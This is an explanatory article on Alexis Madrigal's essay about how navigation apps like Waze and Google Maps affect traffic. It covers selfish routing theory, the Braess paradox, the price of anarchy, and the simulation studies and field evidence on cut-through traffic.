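# Alexis Madrigal's "The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps"

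## What does the essay argue, and what did it rest on?

*The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* is an essay by the American journalist Alexis Madrigal about how navigation apps affect road traffic. The Atlantic published it in March 2018, and Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government employees, republished the full text. Navigation apps such as Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps use live traffic data to suggest routes. Madrigal argues that by giving each driver the fastest route, these apps push cars onto streets that weren't built for the traffic, and that they may slow everyone down once enough people use them.

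Madrigal was then a staff writer at The Atlantic who often covered technology. Since June 2021 he has co-hosted Forum on KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster. KQED lists earlier jobs at Wired and Fusion and time as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley.

The essay's research also comes from Berkeley. Alexandre Bayen, who directed the university's Institute of Transportation Studies, gave a talk on navigation apps at a campus event, the Cal Future Forum, in May 2017. His team presented its work again at the Transportation Research Board's annual meeting in early 2018, and that February the university promoted a video of the talk with a short notice by Sanders (2018), *Why traffic apps make congestion worse*. Madrigal's essay followed about six weeks later. Bayen had made much the same argument on Bay Area radio a year before the essay, in Wirtschafter (2017), *Driving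 apps like Waze are creating new traffic problems*.

### How an app picks a route, and how planners used to

Phones report their positions as they move, and the app uses these reports to work out how fast traffic is going on each road. It then offers the driver the route with the shortest total time. Predicting what a road will be like when the driver gets there is harder. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that Google combines live speeds with past patterns. For example, a freeway that usually runs at 65 miles an hour at six in the morning may slow to 15 to 20 in the late afternoon. The app also considers whether a road is paved, how large and direct it is, what local governments report about speed limits and closures, and what drivers report about crashes.

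Road size is on that list because a highway is often quicker for the driver than a small street with many stops. Nothing on the list measures how many cars a residential street can take before its residents suffer.

Planners did care about that number and had a way of protecting it. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a Berkeley dissertation that Bayen supervised, describes the system. American engineers sort roads into arterials (freeways and other main roads), collectors and local streets. Direction signs lead drivers from a local street to a collector and then to an arterial, and return them to smaller roads only near their destination. Traffic therefore gathers on the roads with the most room. The simplest planning model assumed that drivers would follow the signs, since the signposted route is normally the fastest on empty roads anyway.

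Cabannes also separates two meanings of a road's capacity, a distinction that explains much of the dispute over apps. Hourly capacity is the traffic a road can carry before it jams, and daily planning capacity is the traffic it can carry before noise, danger and wear become a serious burden on residents. A quiet street can be far over its daily limit while cars still move along it quickly, so an app that measures speed would rate it as a good shortcut.

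Fremont, a city on the commuting route out of Silicon Valley, had plenty of these shortcuts. When its transportation engineer, Noe Veloso, typed in a common northbound trip for Wirtschafter, Google Maps suggested a route that no system of road signs would, leaving the freeway, winding through the neighborhoods and rejoining the same freeway.

### The argument

Madrigal first observes that drivers have always looked after themselves, but they used to do less damage because they knew fewer routes. Most stuck to the freeway and the main roads, and only a few knew the back way. He calls the planners' arrangements a "nudging infrastructure", and he thinks the apps are destroying it because now everyone knows the back way. Commuters have it on their phones, Uber and Lyft drivers follow it for a living, and trucking firms use their own software. He calls the result a "more perfect selfishness",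 from which he takes his title. He uses the word in the technical sense of selfish routing, in which each driver takes the route that is fastest for them and ignores the delay it causes others, so it doesn't imply that the driver is a bad person.

The first consequence is that cars leave the crowded freeway and clog local side streets and their intersections. Bayen tells Madrigal that these streets were never meant to handle the traffic.

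Madrigal's larger claim depends on how many drivers use the apps. When few do, an app helps them a good deal and probably helps other drivers too, since every car that leaves the queue shortens it. As more drivers receive the same advice, the alternative routes also fill up, and the benefit could disappear for everyone. Madrigal traces this worry to 1991 studies of driver information. He describes the possible loss with a transportation engineering term, the "price of anarchy", which compares traffic when drivers each choose the best route for themselves with the best traffic the same roads could allow.

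At this point the shortcut can stop being shorter, and all drivers together can also end up slower than they would be without the apps. The essay blurs these two effects a little. Rose-Margaret Itua, an engineering professor who commutes through Fremont, told Wirtschafter that she had given up on Google's alternative routes because everyone else was stuck on them too. Her experience is good evidence that shortcuts stop being shorter. It is consistent with drivers being slower overall but doesn't establish it.

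Madrigal says in one sentence that driverless cars could deepen the problem, but gives no reason. A likely one appears in slides by Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, which list autonomous driving and ridesharing as an accelerating trend because both rely on GPS apps. A human driver can ignore a suggested turn into a neighborhood, but a self-driving car presumably will not. Automated cars could equally well take the best route for society, an idea Wirtschafter's report had already raised. Which route they take depends on what manufacturers program them to minimize.

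### The evidence

The essay centers on a simulation that Bayen showed in his 2017 talk. His team built it in Aimsun, a commercial program that simulates individual vehicles on a road network. An accident blocks traffic on a freeway, and the simulation runs twice, once with no app users and once with 20 percent of drivers using an app. In the second run, the app users head for the exits. Queues form at the off-ramps and back up into the freeway, delaying even drivers who never meant to leave it, and the side streets fill as well. Laura Bliss, who described the same simulation for CityLab in 2019, adds the most important result, which is that total time in traffic went up.

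This simulation is the only evidence in the essay that bears on the larger claim, and it usefully shows a mechanism. An off-ramp is narrow, and if a fifth of the drivers try to use it at once, they can block the road behind them. But the simulation covers only one accident on one freeway. A crash gives app users an unusually strong reason to leave together, so the effect may be quite different in ordinary slow traffic.

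Much also depends on how sophisticated the simulated app is, which Madrigal doesn't discuss. In later Aimsun experiments by the Berkeley group, as Cabannes describes them, app users received new travel times every minute and could change course, while everyone else kept to a fixed route. The simulated app used past and present conditions but made no forecast, so it kept sending people to roads that looked empty but soon filled up. Google says it does forecast traffic. If the 2017 simulation worked the same way as the later ones, some of the trouble at the off-ramps came from the app's failure to forecast, and better software would reduce it even if everyone stayed just as selfish.

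Madrigal's evidence about side streets is a chart and a map. He writes that Bayen's team "showed" residents' concerns to be real. In the chart, from a 2016 presentation, app users spend many more minutes on low-capacity roads, meaning residential and other local streets planned for few vehicles a day. "Showed" is too strong if the chart plots simulated drivers rather than counted cars, as it very probably does. A 2016 Berkeley paper, which Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes, reports the same pattern as the output of a model of Los Angeles.

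The map is indirect evidence of real traffic problems. It marks places in California where the press had reported such problems on side streets, and the team found dozens of these stories in a short time. There is little doubt that many people were angry. It is less certain that apps were the cause, because the Bay Area was growing and would have had more commuters even without Waze. Cabannes accepts that only traffic data can separate the effect of the apps from the effect of more people wanting to drive.

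To show how common the apps had become, Madrigal cites a 2015 Pew Research Center survey and writes that nine in ten American smartphone owners at least sometimes get driving directions from maps on their phones. The survey question was broader. According to Pew's *More Americans using smartphones for getting directions, streaming TV* (2016), nine in ten smartphone owners used their phones for "directions, recommendations or other information related to their location", which would include looking for a nearby pizza place. Pew's narrower figure comes from Anderson and Smith's *The smartphone* (2015), which found that 67 percent of owners used turn-by-turn navigation while driving at least occasionally, and 31 percent did so frequently.

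The mistake matters less than one might expect, because the argument doesn't depend on the 90 percent figure. Madrigal puts smartphone ownership at a little over 70 percent, and 31 percent of 70 percent is about 22 percent of adults, close to the share of app users in Bayen's simulation. The match is rough, since even a frequent user doesn't turn the app on for every trip.

### Who is the herdsman?

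Madrigal uses the "tragedy of the commons", a phrase the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, to explain how sensible choices could add up to a bad result. In Hardin's example, herders share a pasture. Each keeps the whole profit from an extra cow and bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so each adds cows until the pasture fails. In Madrigal's version, the roads are the pasture, the mapping software is the herdsman, and the drivers are the cattle.

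He adds that the outcome is the same, which is doubtful because he has changed who decides. Hardin has many herders, and none of them can save the grass by holding back. If drivers are the cattle, the few companies that write the software decide, and in 2018 Google owned both Waze and Google Maps. A herder who owns a large share of the animals also suffers a large share of the harm from overgrazing, so he has a reason for restraint that Hardin's herders lack. In the Berkeley group's own version of the comparison (Cabannes), the cows are vehicles, eating the grass is choosing a route, and there is no herdsman.

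Drivers, unlike cattle, can change herdsman, which is a problem for Madrigal's picture. A commenter on *Mapping Apps Like Waze, Google Maps, and Apple Maps May Make Traffic Conditions Worse*, a post about the essay on the technology news site Slashdot, argued that if one app began holding drivers back for the common good, somebody would write another that didn't, and everyone would switch to it. On that view, there is still a tragedy of the commons, with the companies in the position of Hardin's herders.

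### What the essay leaves open

Madrigal says it is clear that local roads get worse, but he uses "might" and "could" when he writes about larger effects. Bayen tells him that nobody has managed an analysis on several scales at once, which could weigh local harm against the effect on a whole region's traffic. Madrigal discusses the idea that heavy use of the apps makes driving worse overall, but says the researchers "have not proven this yet". Bayen calls it "an open problem" and asks for caution.

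Yet near the top of the essay, Bayen calls the problem "vastly overlooked" and predicts something much worse. The early quotation can fairly be read as his hunch and the later one as his finding, but readers who stopped early would have seen only the hunch.

A Google spokesperson told Madrigal that Google Maps tries to model the changing world accurately and is always improving its directions, which doesn't address whether good directions for each driver produce good traffic overall. Lyft and Uber declined to comment, and Apple didn't respond. The best available reply was Waze's statement to Wirtschafter a year earlier that its app "is designed to spread cars out across the grid and alleviate traffic". Bayen agreed then that apps can do this at first, but he disagreed with Waze about what happens later, when very large numbers of drivers follow the same kind of advice.

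The essay ends with one remedy, Bayen's proposal that the apps work together to spread drivers over different routes. Sanders describes the idea a little more fully, saying the apps should split commuters among parallel routes that are equally good for them and can handle the traffic. Madrigal thinks this would be a "tough sell" among competitors. He proposes no law, regulator or toll, although Bayen and Wirtschafter had earlier asked for state and local governments to take part and suggested a charge for each mile driven or a bonus for driving outside rush hour. Google tried a form of the remedy in ten US cities in 2026.

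### Reception

The essay spread quickly, often without its caveats. CityLab republished it on March 15, 2018, according to Brasuell (2018), whose *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help* summarized it for the planning site Planetizen the next day. NextDraft's newsletter item *Fast And Furious* said that the apps' routes can end up being terrible for everyone else, without mentioning an open problem. Boing Boing presented the Berkeley research under a headline that said city throughput goes up. In a 283-comment thread, Slashdot's readers argued over whether it was fair to call anyone selfish for using available information, and one complained that the article's own qualifications contradicted much of the summary at the top.

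In November 2019, Bliss built a long CityLab essay around the argument, repeating both the simulation and the 90 percent figure. By then Bayen had gone beyond calling the matter "an open problem". He believed that in many crowded cities the apps were creating more problems than they solved, and that the companies' own data would prove it if a public agency ever subpoenaed them. Bliss attributed this belief to Bayen and wrote that there was not enough research or data to say for sure.

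## How can the fastest route for each driver slow everyone down?

When every driver takes the fastest route, drivers as a group can spend more time on the road than necessary. Economists have known this since at least 1920, when Arthur Pigou described a simple pair of roads on which it happens. Each car delays the others, but drivers who choose the fastest route for themselves ignore this delay. Economists call this kind of harm, which one person's choice imposes on other people, an externality.

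### Equilibrium and optimum

If the same people make the same trips every day and change route whenever they could save time, traffic may settle into a pattern in which no driver could save time by switching. In this pattern, called the user equilibrium, all the routes in use between two places take equally long, and no unused route is faster. J. G. Wardrop described it in 1952. In game theory it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by being the only one to change strategy.

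The social optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time for all drivers. It may require some drivers to take a slower route than the fastest one available to them, so traffic can shift away from this pattern once those drivers know about a faster route and are free to take it.

The standard measure of the price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at user equilibrium to total travel time at the social optimum, though Madrigal's essay, as Route Fifty reprinted it, calls it a "difference". A ratio of 1 means that selfish routing wastes no time, and 1.07 means that drivers spend 7 percent longer on the road than they need to. Researchers can use the ratio to compare places of different sizes, such as a small town and Los Angeles.

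### A hundred cars and a short link

Cabannes illustrates the problem with a small network that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess introduced in 1968. A hundred cars travel from A to D, through either B or C. Links AB and CD get slower as more cars use them, each taking 1 + x/100, where x is the number of cars on the link. Links AC and BD take 2 regardless of traffic, and a connecting link from B to C takes 0.25. The dissertation gives no unit for these times, but they can be read as hours.

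First suppose that drivers without apps don't know about the link BC. If nobody uses an app, fifty cars take each route, and every trip takes 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 hours. This is also the social optimum.

Now one driver who used to go through B gets an app that suggests the route A-B-C-D. This route takes 1.5 + 0.25 + 1.5 = 3.25 hours, which saves the driver fifteen minutes. But the extra car on CD delays each of the fifty cars already there by a hundredth of an hour, or 36 seconds. Together those drivers lose thirty minutes, so total travel time rises by fifteen minutes.

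Let *a* be the share of drivers who use an app. The others still divide evenly between the two outer routes, so AB and CD each carry 50 + 50*a* cars and take 1.5 + *a*/2 hours. Up to a share of one half, the trip times are:

- app users: 3.25 + *a*
- everyone else: 3.5 + *a*/2

The first drivers to adopt the app save time. When 25 percent of drivers use it, their trips are back to 3.5 hours, the time everyone had before there were apps, while other drivers need a little over 3.6. No app user would want to give it up, because driving without it is slower. At 50 percent, both groups take 3.75 hours and the shortcut no longer saves time. Adding more app users then changes nothing, and traffic stays at 50 cars on BC and 25 on each outer route. This is the user equilibrium, and the price of anarchy is 3.75/3.5, or about 1.07.

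Every driver's trip now takes fifteen minutes longer than when nobody knew about the link, and closing it would help them all. This is the Braess paradox, in which an extra road makes every trip slower. Cabannes compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both betray than when neither does.

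The essay blurs an app's effect on its user with its effect on everyone's average travel time, but the example separates them. The shortcut stays quicker until half the drivers use an app, while average travel time rises from the first app user onward. Drivers therefore can't tell from their own time savings whether apps are helping traffic as a whole.

### The same roads with a better result

Changing one assumption reverses this. Suppose that drivers without apps know only the route through BC, perhaps because every sign points that way. With no app users, all hundred cars crowd onto AB and CD, and each trip takes 2 + 0.25 + 2 = 4.25 hours. The first app user finds an outer route that takes only 4 hours. As more drivers follow, they relieve the crowded links. When a share *a* of drivers use apps, they take 4 − *a*/2 hours and the others take 4.25 − *a*. Both times fall to 3.75 hours when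 half the drivers use apps.

| Share of app users | Average trip if the others don't know BC | Average trip if the others know only the route through BC | Average time a driver could save by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.50 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 3.59 | 3.97 | 0.09 |
| 50% or more | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

The roads, the cars and the final traffic pattern are the same in both cases, so whether the apps did harm depends on what drivers knew before they had them. Real cities probably have a mix of the two cases. Most drivers used to stay on the signposted main roads, which could jam while other roads had room. Apps can help everyone in that situation. But they also reveal small connecting streets that let more cars reach the same bottleneck. Nobody can tell from theory alone which effect is larger in a given city, so Bayen had good reason to call the matter an open problem.

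Madrigal suggests that apps may "increase the price of anarchy". Strictly, they can't, because that ratio depends on the roads and the trips people make, and it is 1.07 in both versions of the example. Apps change how close traffic is to the equilibrium used to calculate the ratio. Madrigal presumably means actual travel time divided by the best possible, which rises from 1 to 1.07 in the first version and falls from about 1.21 to 1.07 in the second.

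### What more app use is certain to do

Cabannes's dissertation models this movement toward equilibrium by dividing drivers into app users, who know every route and take the fastest, and others, who know only some routes. The "average deviation incentive" is the time the average driver could save by being the only one to switch to the fastest route. Cabannes proves that this incentive never rises as app use grows, and that it falls to zero when everyone uses an app.

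Part of the reason is that app users are already on the fastest route, so only the other drivers can gain by switching, and their number shrinks as more people use apps. The harder part of the proof shows that the gap between their routes and the fastest ones, averaged over all trips, can't widen as this happens.

This can be true whether total travel time rises or falls. Drivers can have less and less reason to regret their routes even as all of them arrive later. In the table, the last column applies to both versions of the example, but average trips get longer in one and shorter in the other.

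The theorem covers every network in the model, and Cabannes also computed larger cases. In one, drivers without an app stay on a highway, while app users can also choose two other roads. Traffic reached user equilibrium when only 18 percent of drivers used an app, so further growth in app use made no difference. In a model of Los Angeles with 96,077 pairs of origins and destinations, Cabannes followed one trip from near Compton to just north of Burbank. A side route was a shortcut for app users until they made up 35 percent of drivers. By then, drivers on other trips had filled it, and app users switched to other routes.

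This result assumes steady traffic, and it holds less consistently when traffic changes while people are driving, as real traffic does. When the Berkeley group simulated individual cars on the I-210 corridor near Los Angeles, the average possible saving generally fell as app use rose. But it went up slightly at several points, including 30 and 50 percent app use, because the simulated app did not forecast traffic.

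### When the informed drivers themselves lose

In the first Braess example, app users' knowledge makes their own trips slower once more than a quarter of drivers have it. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study which road networks allow this to happen. They compare traffic before and after one group of drivers learns about additional roads, and they call the result an informational Braess paradox if that group's trips become slower.

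Whether extra information can slow down the drivers who receive it depends on the shape of the road network. It never does if the network is a "series of linearly independent" parts. These parts are joined end to end, and every route through a part has at least one link that no other route through it uses. On any other network, some set of travel times for the links would make the informed drivers' trips longer.

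The Braess network fails this test because the paper treats roads as two-way. Drivers can then also take the route A-C-B-D, which has no link of its own. It shares AC with A-C-D, the middle link with A-B-C-D, and BD with A-B-D.

On the simple networks, the informed drivers are safe because if they leave one road for another, the road they left becomes emptier, and they can always go back to it. In the Braess network, the new route uses crowded links from both of the old ones, so going back may not get them out of the traffic.

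Acemoglu and colleagues note that few real road networks are simple enough to pass the test, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. This is a fair reading, but it doesn't establish how often the paradox occurs. The theorem shows only that some set of travel times would produce the loss, not that the travel times in Los Angeles or any other city do.

Passing the test does not mean that apps are harmless, because the guarantee covers only the drivers who receive the new information. Suppose there are two roads like Pigou's, a highway that always takes 2 hours and a back road that takes 1 + x/100 hours when x drivers use it. Fifty locals take the back road in 1.5 hours, while fifty other drivers know only the highway. If an app tells those fifty about the back road, they move onto it until it takes 2 hours as well. Their trip takes as long as before, but every local now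 drives for an extra half hour, and the average trip has gone from 1.75 hours to 2. This example seems closer to the complaints about cut-through traffic than the Braess paradox is.

### Traffic that never settles

Each example so far has ended in an equilibrium. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) showed that traffic might never reach one if drivers respond to live conditions during their trips.

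In the simplest model, two identical highways run side by side and cars arrive at a constant rate. Arriving drivers gradually shift toward whichever highway is faster at that moment, and they shift more quickly when the gap is larger. Suppose the left highway is less crowded. A growing share of drivers choose it until it is as crowded as the right one. Neither is faster at that point, but most arriving cars are still going left, so the left highway becomes slower and drivers begin to shift back. If both highways are congested, these swings continue indefinitely without getting smaller. In free-flowing traffic they die out, because a highway below its capacity lets more cars out when more cars are on it.

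The drivers in this model always have accurate, current travel times. The delay comes from the time congestion takes to build up and clear, and from drivers' gradual response to it. Old data can cause similar trouble. Cabannes gives the example of an app that updates travel times only every twenty minutes, and so keeps sending cars to a road long after it has filled up.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti propose controlling how strongly routes respond to congestion, for instance by changing how often apps update their suggestions. In their simulation of a seven-link network, this made the swings in traffic die out. It wouldn't lower the price of anarchy, because selfish drivers would still settle at the same user equilibrium that traffic had been swinging around.

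It is uncertain how much of this happens on real roads. The paper finds its model consistent with one day of traffic on two Southern California freeways, which is weak evidence. Other reasonable assumptions also give a different result. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) studies two routes that can each admit only a limited number of cars. In its model, app users respond directly to current travel times instead of drifting, and the traffic always settles down.

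When many drivers use an app and nearly all follow its advice, average travel time can rise, and some cars may queue at the start and never get onto either route, even though the two routes together have room for them. The app in the model compares travel times on the routes but leaves out the wait to enter them, so it can keep recommending a route that can't admit cars any faster. A real app might detect the queue, which would make the problem smaller.

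People may also learn to respond better to congestion information. In the laboratory experiment *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone this information made outcomes worse at first. Participants then adjusted, and in the long run informing some or all of them worked better than informing nobody. Commuters have time to adjust on a route they drive every day, but not when they are caught behind an unexpected crash.

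### The studies of 1991

Madrigal traces these worries to work from 1991, long before smartphones, when engineers were planning navigation devices for cars. In *System performance and user response under real-time information in a congested traffic corridor*, Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan (1991) simulated commuters who could change route at any junction. They varied the fraction of drivers with a device and how determined those drivers were to save time, and looked at the effect on the whole corridor. The Berkeley simulations and the essay's claim that the benefits fade as use grows both descend directly from this work.

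Madrigal's other quotation from that year is that information can worsen congestion by leading drivers to change their departure times. It comes from the next article in the same journal issue, *Does providing information to drivers reduce traffic congestion?*, in which De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) modeled a morning rush hour. Commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and each route's capacity varies unpredictably from day to day. Expected travel costs fall when every driver has perfect information about the capacities, but they may not fall when the information is imperfect. One can imagine a mistaken report of clear roads persuading too many people to leave at the same time.

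This supports the essay less well than Madrigal suggests. He worries about too many drivers having information, but in this model everyone can have it and benefit if it is perfect. The paper does identify something that the route-choice models leave out. Cabannes, for example, holds the number of trips and departure times fixed, so the model can't show whether an app encourages people to leave at a worse time or to drive when they would otherwise have stayed home.

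### What travel time leaves out

These models also leave out residents who aren't driving, an omission that matters more to the people in Madrigal's essay who complain about traffic. The models count only drivers' time, so even the social optimum is just the best result for drivers. It could involve a steady stream of cars past a school if this saved enough minutes elsewhere.

For the Los Angeles network, Cabannes uses a formula that dates back to a 1964 manual from the US Bureau of Public Roads. It multiplies the travel time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15(f/c)⁴, where f is the traffic on the road and c is its hourly capacity. At half of capacity, traffic adds less than 1 percent to the travel time, although a residential street may by then be far over its daily planning capacity.

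The mathematics could include noise, polluted air, crashes and road damage. Cabannes points out that the "travel time" of a link can stand for anything to be minimized, such as emissions, and a planner could in principle add a charge for each car that passes a bedroom window. Somebody would first have to decide the size of the charge, and there would be no reason for a driver's app to count it unless the driver had to pay it.

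## Have navigation apps made traffic worse?

Navigation apps have probably increased traffic on some local streets. Their effect on citywide traffic is much less clear, because nearly all the evidence comes from simulations whose results depend heavily on assumptions about drivers who don't use an app.

### A gain for the city and a loss for its neighborhoods

The Berkeley group had modeled both effects two years before Madrigal wrote about them. In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (2016), Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen divided Los Angeles drivers into two classes. App users take the fastest route, whatever roads it uses. Other drivers know little about smaller roads or current travel times, so they favor high-capacity roads, which seem safe and quick. The researchers calculated the equilibrium for different shares of app users.

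In this model, app use could add 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour to low-capacity roads, roughly tripling their traffic. (One vehicle-mile is one car driving one mile.) Traffic on high-capacity roads fell by only about 10 percent. Total vehicle-miles and average travel time also fell.

The percentages differ so much because local roads carried very little traffic at first. If an extra 0.34 million vehicle-miles tripled their traffic, they started with about 0.17 million. Total traffic fell, so the high-capacity roads lost more than the local roads gained and must have started with more than 3.4 million. Local roads therefore started with less than 5 percent of the traffic. A small part of a highway's traffic is enough to transform a residential street, though drivers still on the highway may hardly notice the difference.

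On March 19, 2018, days after Madrigal's essay appeared, Boing Boing reported this paper as good news for the city's traffic and bad news for its neighborhoods. That is a fair reading, but it seems to conflict with the essay, which used the same team's research to suggest that everyone might end up slower. The essay's accident simulation doesn't contradict the Los Angeles model, because that model assumes steady traffic and can't represent queues that spread back from freeway exits.

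The city's gain also comes partly from how the model treats drivers without apps. In the model, they crowd onto some roads while other roads have room, as in the version of the Braess example where apps helped. The model is therefore good evidence that apps would help Los Angeles traffic if people drove this way before apps, but it doesn't show that they did.

### Traffic beside the I-210

The best measurements come from I-210, a freeway that runs east from Pasadena. Cabannes used detectors in the road surface to compare evening rush hours on March weekdays between 2013 and 2017. The median number of cars leaving the freeway rose by half at the Michillinda Avenue exit and tripled at Baldwin Avenue. Google Maps often recommended both exits in 2017.

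The dissertation also uses speeds from INRIX, a traffic data company, to track travel times on five routes from Pasadena to Azusa during the evening rush. Between 2014 and 2015, travel times on the four routes that used parallel roads rose about 20 percent, or around five minutes. The freeway still took about 15 minutes.

Cabannes offers two possible explanations for the freeway's unchanged travel time. The cars that left may have been too few to matter on a road where each lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour. Or other people, who had been avoiding driving because of congestion, may have taken their place. In the second case, residents got more traffic without freeway trips becoming any faster, although more people were able to travel.

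Between four and five o'clock on one afternoon, March 10, 2014, the freeway and the four alternatives took almost the same time. Traffic at user equilibrium would look like this, and Cabannes treats the similar times as a sign that drivers were using live information. But drivers who listen to radio traffic reports, or who know the area well, could produce the same pattern. The date is also early, because most of the growth at Baldwin Avenue came later.

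The average travel times also don't explain why an app would send someone driving all the way from Pasadena to Azusa off the freeway. If five minutes was a 20 percent increase, the parallel routes took about 25 minutes in 2014, ten more than the freeway. The extra cars at the exits may have left the freeway on unusually bad days, or their drivers may have been making other trips.

A detector at an exit counts a commuter who will rejoin the freeway two miles later the same way it counts a resident driving home, and it doesn't record whether either driver used an app. Cabannes argues that growth in local demand is unlikely to explain a threefold increase by itself. This seems right, but we can't tell from the counts how much of the increase came from apps.

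Data that follow individual vehicles can at least identify cut-through traffic. Cabannes cites a study in Pleasanton, California, which found that 84 percent of the cars on Laurel Creek Drive in 2016 were cutting through. That figure doesn't show how much of the traffic apps caused, since some drivers already knew the shortcuts. A better test would compare the same trips before and after apps became common, or compare exits that apps recommend with similar exits that they don't.

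The companies that run the apps have the data for such a test because phones record where their users go. In 2022, Cabannes knew of no traffic control center or city traffic engineer in the United States or Europe with access to it, although France had passed a rule requiring navigation apps to share traffic data. Privacy is a serious obstacle because a record of a car's movements is usually also a record of a person's. Many apps are trying to store less of this data.

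### How much app use is too much?

Madrigal argues more broadly that the benefits of navigation apps fade, and may reverse, as more drivers use them. Researchers have run several simulations to try to find the level of use at which this happens.

Keimer, Laurent-Brouty and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management*, simulated traffic on the I-210 and two parallel roads in a model where most drivers without an app stayed on the freeway. When about 17 percent of drivers used an app, travel times on the three routes became equal, so the shortcuts no longer saved time. They also point out that traffic lights and stop signs make the parallel roads less efficient at moving cars than a freeway, so a diversion that helps the freeway can still be a poor use of the roads as a whole.

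In Cabannes's more detailed simulation of the same corridor, the app didn't forecast traffic, so its predictions got worse when use rose above 30 percent. However, the experiment changed app use for only one of more than 4,000 pairs of origins and destinations. It shows how drivers who follow an app's advice can make that advice less accurate for one trip, but not what happens to a region when 30 percent of all its drivers use an app.

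Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*, did change app use for everyone. They simulated part of Fremont from 2 to 8 p.m., with about 130,000 vehicles, nearly half of them passing through. As in the I-210 simulation, only app users can change route during a trip. The researchers assigned the other drivers routes from a user equilibrium calculation, so even these drivers start with good routes.

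Traffic moved best when between 30 and 60 percent of drivers used an app, with shorter delays and fewer cars waiting to enter the network. Results were poor at 90 and 100 percent, but also when nobody used an app. The study therefore supports Madrigal's idea that apps help up to a point, but it gives little reason to think that a city where everyone uses one is worse off than a city without them.

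Bagabaldo and colleagues also borrowed a model from the study of epidemics. In this model, a congested road can "infect" other roads and later recover, and the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate measures how readily congestion spreads. The ratio was lowest at 40 percent app use. It was about 1.34 at 50 percent and 1.45 at 100 percent, a modest difference. The model counts a road as congested whenever cars move at less than 90 percent of the speed limit, so many of the "infected" roads were only slightly slow. The researchers advise caution in applying their results to other places.

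Google's own simulation produced a more favorable result. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) recreated a day of traffic in Salt Lake City using routes people had actually driven. They then assigned some of the cars, equal in number to the requests for Google Maps directions, to the route that was fastest at departure. These drivers saved 6.5 percent of their travel time on average, and those whose route changed saved 12.5 percent.

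These figures cover only the drivers who received directions, not any delay that the new routes caused everyone else, so they don't measure the effect on the city. The simulated day was also in December 2020, when the pandemic had reduced congestion, which leaves open how apps perform on crowded roads. But some drivers in the "before" case may already have been following an app, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was.

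### Do apps spread traffic out or concentrate it?

The Berkeley studies describe apps as spreading traffic from highways onto smaller roads, but a group in Pisa found nearly the opposite. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2026; first version 2024), Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from leading navigation services and GPS records of real trips. As more drivers followed the services, traffic gathered on fewer roads, mainly highways and other large ones. When all drivers followed them, the number of road segments in use was up to 14 percent lower than when none did.

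Carbon dioxide emissions fell when only a few drivers used the apps. Beyond a certain level of use, which varied by city and app, the savings shrank, disappeared or turned into an increase. To find out why, the group repeated the experiment on an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars made the same trip, emissions kept falling as app use rose. When two streams of cars crossed in the middle, emissions stopped falling, because the best routes for both streams met at the same intersections.

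The two groups disagree less than it appears, because they make very different assumptions about how people drive without apps. For each driver without an app, the Pisa simulation distorts the estimated travel time of every road, multiplying it by a random number between one and five. The driver then takes the route that looks fastest, so two neighbors going to the same place may take different streets. Apps correct these mistakes and bring both neighbors onto the same efficient roads. In the Berkeley model of Los Angeles, drivers without apps are already together on the highways, so apps move some of them onto other roads.

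| Simulation | Drivers without an app | Result of app use |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Thai and colleagues | Favor high-capacity roads | Shorter average trips, about three times the traffic on local roads |
| Salt Lake City, Arora and colleagues | Follow recorded routes, some perhaps chosen by an app | App users save 6.5 percent of their time |
| Fremont, Bagabaldo and colleagues | Keep to fixed routes from a calculated equilibrium | Least delay at 30 to 60 percent app use |
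| Florence, Milan and Rome, Cornacchia and colleagues | Take randomly altered versions of the fastest route | Traffic on fewer roads, emission savings that fade or reverse |

The Berkeley assumption is probably closer to how people drive. In *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks*, the Pisa group and a Berkeley researcher accept that drivers mostly prefer highways and ring roads to smaller roads (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025). They also cite an estimate that 16 percent of routes using highways have a quicker alternative. If so, an app would move some drivers onto other roads but leave most highway drivers where they are.

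Both effects can occur in the same city. An app may take one driver off a poor, winding back route and send another down a residential street to avoid a jam. People on the small streets that lose traffic would welcome the Pisa result, but people who live beside a ring road would get more noise and pollution. Madrigal says little about this second group, perhaps because planners intended main roads to be busy.

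The Pisa simulation is also limited because its recommended routes don't respond to the congestion that the simulated drivers create. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that adding this feedback would make traffic even more concentrated. But it could instead spread traffic out, since an app that detects a jam on a main road will send the next driver somewhere else. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about many drivers getting the same advice than for predicting where traffic will go during a jam.

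### Crashes and complaints

Residents complain about more than travel times and emissions. Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analyzed 90 news articles about incidents that the press connected to navigation technology. The problems included congestion, pollution, accidents and damage to roads.

The Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the research, gives more detail in *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. The team searched a news database for English-language reports from 2010 to 2023. Half of the reported disruptions were traffic jams, and a third were heavy vehicles passing through, often on unsuitable roads. Accidents made up a third of the safety hazards.

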